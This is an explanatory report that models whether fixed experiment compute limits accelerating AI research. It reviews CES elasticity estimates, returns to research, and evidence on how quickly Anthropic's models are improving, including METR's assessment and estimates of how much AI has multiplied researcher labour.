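Good proposals also still have to be confirmed at a larger scale. If ASI-Arch had proposed only its 106 winners and skipped the small tests, training them at the larger size, which was only 340 million weights, would still have taken about 2,650 GPU-hours. Perfect proposals would therefore have cut the search's compute by a factor of 7.5.

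## In theory, can more research labour make up for a fixed supply of compute?

Like ASI-Arch, AI research as a whole may need compute to confirm even good ideas. If AI multiplies research labour while experiment compute stays fixed, how much does software progress speed up?

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Better software would let the same chips do more research, which would improve the software again. If this loop kept speeding up without new hardware, researchers would call it a software intelligence explosion.

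### How fixed compute can cap the speed

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

> Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. Each is measured relative to today, so all three start at 1. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Compute and labour are complements if ρ is below 0 and substitutes if it is above 0.

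To find the top speed, keep K at 1 and let L grow. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero. With ρ = −1, for example, a thousandfold increase in labour makes it 1/1,000. The labour term disappears, which leaves:

> maximum speed = α^(1/ρ), or 2^(−1/ρ) with equal weights (α = 0.5)

At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^α × L^(1 − α), which has no maximum. With equal weights, speed then grows with the square root of labour, so 100 times the labour gives 10 times the speed. These are the speeds for equal weights and fixed compute:

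| ρ | σ | 2× labour | 10× labour | 1,000× labour | 100,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.37 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no limit |

The cap also depends on the weights. With ρ = −0.5, it is 4 for equal weights, 2.25 if compute has two-thirds of the weight, and 9 if compute has one-third. With equal weights, the 7.5-fold saving that perfect proposals would have brought ASI-Arch would correspond to a ρ of about −0.34, although one search on small models is weak evidence about research in general.

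### The argument over the cap

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought sets out the case for a low cap and then argues against it. The case for the cap is that people find out what works in machine learning by running experiments, which need compute. More researchers can use the compute better, but only up to a point. After that, progress slows because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last.

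Researchers at Epoch AI had quantified this objection using a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, which found an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, so software progress could never exceed about 6 times today's pace. Economists' estimates for other settings run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the cap between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

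Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital often varies by only about a factor of two. The table shows that doubling labour raises speed to 1.33 if the cap is 2 and to 1.41 if there is no cap, so a small measurement error could hide whether there is a cap.

Long-run studies also find values of ρ closer to zero. One explanation is that firms need time to reorganise production around a new mix of inputs. Automated researchers might do this in days or weeks. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the company's best. The median guess was 6 times faster.

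These points make the manufacturing figure a poor guide, but they don't show that the cap is high. Davidson argues for a high cap by considering what unlimited labour could do with today's chips. It could choose and design experiments better, stop bad runs early, test ideas in smaller models and make every part of the code more efficient. He finds a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. This is his judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers.

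Some of these gains have limits of their own. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that if the low-level code on a chip already runs at 50% efficiency, it can get at most twice as fast. But the gains could multiply. A factor of 2 from faster code, 4 from better-chosen experiments and 4 from smaller ones would give a combined factor of 32.

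The biggest disagreement is about smaller experiments. Davidson argues that research needs experiments rather than compute itself, and that better software reduces the compute each experiment requires. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Doubling both inputs of the CES function doubles the speed, whatever the value of ρ, so the cap no longer applies.

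The critics answer that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Developers use better software to make those models more capable, so near-frontier experiments need no less compute than before. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

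That reply is weaker for a single company, which can increase its spending on experiments and training together. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were unsure how far many small experiments could replace large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the main improvements grew with scale, which also supports the critics, although Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the evidence for such a bottleneck shaky.

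Davidson's last argument is that the CES function assumes research is limited by its weakest link. Developers may instead have several routes to better AI, such as better data or better software around an existing model, and they need only one of these routes to use little compute.

Overall, he gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software) could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. He isn't sure that he and Epoch AI disagree about the conclusion. Even in his preferred range, compute could become a serious limit after the first few orders of magnitude.

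In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make the opposite assumption, that experiment compute is the only input to better algorithms. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, they find that AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than if the past trend continued. They chose the assumption because it is plausible and simple, but it also rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start.

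### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI companies instead of factories. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They assume that a company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. This gives:

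> ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. With σ = 2, a company would use 100 times as much compute per employee, and its spending on compute would rise tenfold relative to its spending on wages. With σ = 0.5, it would use only 3.2 times as much compute per employee, and its relative spending on compute would fall by about two-thirds.

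Compute became much cheaper over the period, and the companies bought so much more of it that Whitfill and Wu estimate a σ of 2.58. By this estimate, labour can easily replace compute, so a fixed supply of compute does not cap research output.

In a second version, they replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, defined as its research compute divided by its training compute. These experiments became more expensive as models grew, but companies kept paying for them. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless they could also run more near-frontier experiments.

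Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates in several ways:

| Data | σ, using compute | σ, using near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| From 2020 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as similar in every case. But 0.89 is below 1, so under that calculation compute and labour are weak complements, with a cap of roughly 300 for equal weights. The estimate for 2020 onwards also has a standard error of 0.67, which is too large to rule out that the two are complements.

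We can't tell from the data which version is right. If raw compute were the correct measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. That is a good reason to doubt the first version. But the second version relies more on the worst data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was one-third of training compute at every company and in every year. They took the ratio from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

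This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although they wanted to measure its effect. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why that equation accounts for 98% of the variation. The true ratio may have been very different. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

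Whitfill and Wu both helped write that later paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues similarly read the limited data as ruling out a software intelligence explosion if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, but say it is unclear whether it does.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Even if labour could replace compute perfectly, progress might still slow down because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Whitfill and Wu describe the improvement of software like this:

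> dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the efficiency of the software, and θ is a constant. F is research effort, a CES function of compute and labour. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, so each further 1% improvement takes more effort than the last.

Suppose AI can do everything that human researchers do, and compute is fixed. Research labour then grows in proportion to A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu find that progress accelerates without limit only under these conditions:

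| Compute and labour | Condition |
|---|---|
| Complements (σ < 1) | φ > 1 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 |
| Substitutes (σ > 1) | φ + λ > 1 |

If research labour and compute are complements, a fixed supply of compute caps research effort. Once effort reaches that cap, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find, in which case human researchers alone could have caused an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible. The more likely result is that progress speeds up as effort approaches the cap, then slows as ideas get harder to find.

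For the other two cases, researchers usually combine the exponents into one number, the returns to research:

> r = λ / (1 − φ)

The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If r is 1.2, doubling the effort makes software 2.3 times as efficient, so the chips can run more than enough extra AI researchers for the next doubling. If r is 0.8, software becomes only 1.7 times as efficient, and progress slows.

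Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates r by comparing growth rates. The efficiency of AI software has risen about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold, so r is only slightly above 1. Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates, including those of Erdil and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill, and Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*:

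| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

If labour and compute are substitutes, an explosion requires r to be above 1, and most of the central estimates are. In the Cobb-Douglas case, r must be above 1/(1 − α), which is 2 for equal weights, and none of the central estimates is that high. So fixed compute could prevent an explosion even without a cap on speed.

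Davidson and Houlden's estimate already allows for fixed compute, so their threshold is still 1, but the allowance is small. They start with 1.4 for computer vision and raise it to 4, mainly because better training also produces more capable models. They then lower it to 3 because compute is fixed, and further adjustments bring it to 1.2. If compute had grown as fast as labour in the past and mattered as much, holding it fixed should have halved the 4 to 2, and the same later adjustments would have given about 0.8. They made a smaller cut partly because growing compute had not increased the number of near-frontier experiments.

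In the short run, the exact value of r matters less than the initial jump in labour. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally good AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In a Cobb-Douglas model with equal weights, the faster thinking speeds up software progress by a factor of 30^0.5 = 5.5. The extra copies contribute a smaller factor of 30^0.3 = 2.8, because they partly duplicate each other's work. Multiplying the two gives a speed-up of about 15. After comparing this with surveys and other estimates, they use a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

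Their model then updates the time that software takes to double in efficiency:

> next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)), with p = 0.3 for their median assumptions

They assume that software now doubles in efficiency every three months. If progress became 8 times faster, the first doubling would take 11 days. Ten doublings would take about 98 days if r stayed at 1.2, and about 146 days if it stayed at 0.8. In either case, software would become a thousand times more efficient within five months, even though progress would be slowing down with r at 0.8.

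In the full model, r also falls as software approaches its physical limits. Davidson and Houlden find a 60% chance that software alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten. All of this assumes an elasticity of 1. If ρ were −0.5 with equal weights, the initial jump could never exceed a factor of 4.

Tadepalli adds a separate condition that AI must be able to do the research, since tasks that only humans can do would otherwise hold back the rest. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, and the model leaves out any shortage of experiment compute.

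Cunningham and colleagues state the condition in terms of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. By their rough calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity over a period when its models gained 16 points, or about 9% per point. The fourfold figure is probably too high, but Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising.

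### Research that cannot run in parallel

Most of these models allow for some duplicated work, but in them enough researchers could still make progress arbitrarily fast. With λ = 0.6, for example, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times faster if labour were the only input. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that this is unrealistic. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements one after another.

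The same is true of AI experiments. Many of the calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and researchers often need the result of one experiment to plan the next. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row, each taking a week to plan and a week to run. Researchers who could plan instantly would finish in 10 weeks instead of 20. More chips would let them run more projects at once, but would not shorten this one much unless the experiments ran faster.

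Many AI researchers working at once would also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating work. This should be easier for them than for people, because they can share code and experiment records without years of training. But copies of the same model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

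Better tools can raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. Trammell gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. If such tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual models still hold. If they improve more slowly but still faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

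Past growth rates can't show which of these will happen, because the number of researchers has never grown as fast as automation would allow.

### Experiments that could settle the question

The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but note that it would be expensive, and Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials. Using AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper and would let the experimenters increase labour a hundredfold. At that level, the speed of research would be 2 if it is capped at 2, and 10 if there is no cap.

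An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers could show which input is scarcer now, but no manager could reliably distinguish a speed-up of 1.33 from one of 1.41. Asking about much larger changes would be more useful but would involve more guesswork.

Companies could also cut a team's compute to measure how much its work slows. With equal weights on compute and labour, a team with a tenth of its usual compute would work at 32% of its normal speed in the Cobb-Douglas case and at 18% with ρ = −1. Davidson and Houlden report that AI researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* expected a much smaller slowdown, to 60% of normal speed. In a Cobb-Douglas model, that would mean a weight on compute of about 0.2, so r would need to exceed only about 1.3 for an explosion.

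To measure the limits on parallel work, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train more efficiently. The results would show when extra agents start to duplicate work, and how much improved coordination tools help.

METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, has begun to compare what people and agents achieve on NanoGPT for the same money. It estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. In early runs, agents were more cost-effective than people only up to a budget somewhere between $0 and $3,000.

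NanoGPT is too small to show whether experiments on small models can replace near-frontier ones. To test that, researchers would have to develop ideas using only small models and then try them in very large training runs, which only a few companies can afford.

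## What does the evidence from AI companies show?

Until someone runs such a trial, the evidence must come from what AI companies spend and how fast their models improve. Most of it concerns Anthropic, which disclosed its finances before selling shares to the public in November 2026 and let METR examine its internal data. Anthropic's models have probably been improving about twice as fast as before, and AI seems to account for much of the speedup. But the company was also buying far more compute, so nobody has yet seen what extra labour does when compute is fixed.

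### Spending on chips and staff

Developers spend more on research compute than on people. Epoch AI broke down the 2025 spending of Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, in millions of dollars:

| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, nine months | Z.ai, six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
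| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Research compute per dollar of staff | at least 1.4 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The Chinese companies' figures come from their own listing documents. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's figures from press reports of the company's projections, and calls these estimates somewhat speculative.

Anthropic's compute spending has since grown from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's is growing about threefold a year. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, so it spent almost six dollars on compute for every dollar on staff.

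In the first half of 2026, the company spent $8.9 billion on compute. Less than a third of that went to serving customers and most went to research and development, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Even if only half of the third-quarter compute bill went to research, that half would have been nearly three times the entire payroll, which includes many people who do no research.

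These figures don't separate experiments from final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 90% share for experiments, but that is for OpenAI in 2024, and the share may be quite different at Anthropic now.

Anthropic has published one estimate of how it divides its research compute, covering 13 to 20 July 2026. Safety work used about 6% and "AI-driven" research and development about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The second category presumably includes the chips that run the AI researchers, and perhaps the experiments they start. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures for the public to follow, but a single week can't show a trend. METR had planned to check the split between capabilities and safety,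 but Anthropic dropped that check before METR reached a conclusion.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

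METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. To include models that the company never released, METR used the date when most employees got access to them. It then compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. A ratio of 1.9 would mean, for example, that scores went from rising by 10 points a year to rising by 19.

| Estimate | Speed since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
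|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes from changing assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone can't rule out a very small acceleration. METR's overall judgement also drew on other evidence, much of which Anthropic redacted.

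METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index scores for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Only the first explanation would make the 1.9 figure too high.

There are other reasons to be careful. Progress at Anthropic was rather slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later rate look more unusual than it is. The best models also already solve a growing share of the benchmark tasks. And the benchmarks test only well-specified tasks whose answers a program or another model can grade, which excludes deciding which experiment to run next.

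The data on unreleased models make the change look more lasting. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data on public models alone could be explained by a single jump, with the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, and no change in the trend. That explanation no longer fits when the newer internal models are included.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, although other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. The figure is subjective, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on one. Brinsa reports that one employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

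METR also found nothing that seemed likely to stop the acceleration over the next year. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report (Chan and Huamani, 2026), lists computing power and data among the limits METR looked for and did not find. Readers can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is believable, since details of what speeds up research would help competitors. But the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement on the two points that matter most here, the 80% and the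 missing bottleneck.

Anthropic's public estimates had been lower. Brinsa reports that in August the company put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. METR read the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report and calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

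### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the rate of progress, how much has it sped up the researchers? Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that the answer is roughly tenfold:

1. **From overall progress to software.** Models improve through better software and bigger training runs. The growth of training compute did not speed up, so software progress must have more than doubled to double the total. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
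2. **From software to labour.** Testing ideas takes compute as well as labour. In a Cobb-Douglas model with equal weights, labour must therefore have increased by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. **From the start of the acceleration to now.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic can't hire people fast enough to make up for this, so AI has to add more and more labour just to keep progress at its new speed. Cotra puts the labour speed-up needed by now at about 10.

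The second step depends heavily on the weights. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, uses an exponent of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute. It attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to software and one-third to larger training runs. To double the total, software progress must then rise to *s*, where:

> (2/3) × s + 1/3 = 2, so s = 2.5
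>
> labour needed = 2.5^(1/0.55) = 5.3 times

Greenblatt considers exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 for labour somewhat plausible too. With the same split between software and training runs, the labour needed comes to:

| Overall progress | Software progress | Labour, exponent 0.7 | Labour, exponent 0.55 | Labour, exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 1.6× | 2.0× | 2.4× | 4.8× |
| 2× | 2.5× | 3.7× | 5.3× | 21× |
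| 3× | 4× | 7.2× | 12× | 102× |

These figures leave out Cotra's third step, which would raise them. They also assume that AI caused the whole acceleration. If AI caused only 80% of a doubling, the middle figure falls from 5.3 to 4.2.

So "about 10" could easily be 3 or 30. It also depends on the company not scaling up compute faster than before, a condition Cotra states in the third step.

Forecasters also disagree about how much labour it takes to double progress. Greenblatt reads the AI Futures Project's model as requiring about 8 times as much. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it was then seeing. Its staff were reporting a gain of about 4 times, so the company seemed to mean a gain of about 40 times. Greenblatt thought a real gain of that size would much more than double progress.

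### How much faster do the researchers think they are?

In October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which is close to Cotra's answer. Their estimate only weakly supports hers, because it comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an earlier, slightly more formal poll from March 2026. The median answer from 130 research staff was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Greenblatt's own guess at the time was only about 1.55 times.

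Part of the gap comes from differences in what people are measuring. The relevant measure for Cotra's argument is what Greenblatt calls serial labour acceleration. This is the number X at which a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having all its staff work X times faster without them at everything, including meetings and thinking. Someone whose current tasks would take 12 times as long without AI may have an X far below 12, because many of those tasks would not have been worth doing by hand.

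Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, lists a few examples from METR staff, such as a tool that shows how a project's tasks depend on each other, and a full redo of a project's statistical method to check a single result.

People can also be wrong about the direction of the effect. Kwa recalls a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools were much weaker then, and the programmers had less practice with them.

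Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by starting with output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on coding and AI helped with nothing else, the Cobb-Douglas model gives:

> speed-up of the researcher = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The overall speed-up barely depends on how easily code and other work substitute for each other. It is 2.75 if they are poor substitutes (an elasticity of 0.5) and 2.91 if they are good substitutes (an elasticity of 2). With poor substitutes, researchers spend less time coding once it gets faster, so they must code 23 times as fast to produce 8 times the code. With good substitutes, they spend most of their time coding, so coding 4.8 times as fast is enough.

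The quality of the code matters more. Anthropic itself says the factor of 8 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa's central estimate from the 2025 trial, which is shaky, is that AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job. If that is right, useful output has risen only 4.4-fold. Kwa gets a factor of 1.84 to 2.08 after also allowing for AI probably helping less with the most important code. Kwa's overall estimate is a factor of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

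That figure is for the spring, and AI use grew quickly afterwards, so it doesn't directly contradict a tenfold gain in October. But it is well below the fourfold gain that staff reported in March. The October figure is probably too high by a similar proportion, and reducing 12 by that much would make it too low for Cotra's argument unless something else also helped the researchers.

### More labour makes more compute worth buying

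Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, suggests that much of the acceleration came from faster growth in the compute used for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. A company whose researchers suddenly had more ideas to test would have a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments.

The interviews give some support to this. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes a researcher who said people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Another researcher was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Brinsa adds that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program. Faster coding therefore increased the demand for compute.

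Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's exponents. Suppose AI makes researchers 4 times as productive:

- With the same compute as before, software progress speeds up by 4^0.55 = 2.1.
- An extra chip is now also worth 2.1 times as much to the company, because there are more good ideas to test on it.
- If chips still cost the same, the company keeps buying until an extra one is again worth only its price. That happens when experiment compute has also grown 4-fold.
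- Software progress is then 4^0.55 × 4^0.45 = 4 times as fast.

On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of that gain and compute 45%. Applying this to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credited to AI gives:

> AI: 80% × 0.55 = 44%
>
> experiment compute: 80% × 0.45 = 36%
>
> other factors: 20%

The result depends on the assumption that a company can buy any amount of extra compute at a constant price. Tadepalli accepts that this is probably false. Extra chips have to come from suppliers who may charge more, or from training and serving customers. If the price rises as the company buys more, it will buy less, and labour will account for more of the gain. The same model gives these results for a tenfold increase in labour:

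| Increase in price with each doubling of compute | Growth in experiment compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10× | 44% |
| 1.5× | 3.1× | 57% |
| 2× | 2.3× | 62% |
| 2.5× | 2.0× | 64% |
| 4× | 1.6× | 68% |

Barlark reports Tadepalli's finding that AI's share reaches 80% only if the price rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. This 80% appears to be AI's share of the combined contribution of AI and compute. If other factors account for 20% of the whole acceleration, AI's share of the whole would be 64%, as in the table, and could reach METR's 80% only if Anthropic had bought no extra experiment compute.

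Anthropic's finances suggest that the price rose. The company bought about half of its third-quarter compute under short-term contracts, which it says cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones. It expects to replace this compute with cheaper capacity later. The higher price makes 44% look too low, but Anthropic did not say how much more it paid, so we can't tell which row of the table is closest.

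The exponents could change the answer in the other direction. In a Cobb-Douglas model, a company that spends sensibly divides its budget between labour and compute in proportion to their exponents. In Epoch AI's figures for 2025, staff accounted for 25% of combined spending on staff and research compute at MiniMax, 28% at Z.ai and at most 41% at Anthropic, all below 55%. If labour's share were 41%, AI's share of the acceleration would be 33% with a constant price. The comparison is rough because research compute includes final training runs and staff costs include people outside research.

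METR and Tadepalli may be counting differently. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made it useful, it is reasonable to credit AI with the whole gain, which is how Tadepalli charitably reads METR's 80%. But that reading doesn't show what would have happened if the chips had not been available. For that we need to separate AI's contribution from compute's, and Tadepalli concludes that the result favours rules that restrict research compute.

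The reply also changes Cotra's estimate. If experiment compute grew in step with labour, on top of its earlier growth, software progress could become 2.5 times as fast with only 2.5 times the labour, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. That is close to Kwa's estimate and far from the staff's estimate of 12.

### Which bottlenecks can be ruled out?

Tom Davidson, who argued in 2025 that compute would not cap progress at a low level, took only limited encouragement from METR's findings. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages:

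- **Better models provide more research labour.** This link is much stronger than Davidson had thought, since a moderate improvement in the models led to a large increase in labour.
- **More labour produces more research.** Progress has roughly doubled in speed without running into a shortage of compute. For Davidson this rules out the strong bottleneck views that some economists hold, but not a bottleneck that appears later, which was always the more plausible kind.
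- **More research produces better models.** This link looks slightly stronger, because part of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning.

Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but thinks it only moderately more likely than before that progress would keep accelerating after that. Progress could also depend on methods that work only in very large models, in which case fixed training compute would slow it down.

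Under Greenblatt's split, software progress has to be about 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to double. An early bottleneck that capped the software speedup at 2 would make that impossible with any amount of labour. With a later bottleneck, the cap of about 6 that follows from the manufacturing data, ten times the labour would make software progress 2.4 times as fast, compared with 3.2 times with no cap. Both figures are within Cotra's range of 2 to 3 or very near it, so we could not tell from a doubling whether software progress would stop speeding up at 6 times its old pace.

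Even the low cap is still possible if the acceleration was smaller than METR thinks. If it was a factor of 1.4, the figure with all developers included, software progress needed to speed up by a factor of only 1.6. With a cap of 2 and equal weights, four times the labour would produce that speedup.

Davidson's argument also works only if the extra progress came from labour. A footnote in the post states that the growth of labour has accelerated but the growth of compute has not. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute grew along with labour, the extra progress is not evidence against the strong view, because the cap applies only while compute is fixed.

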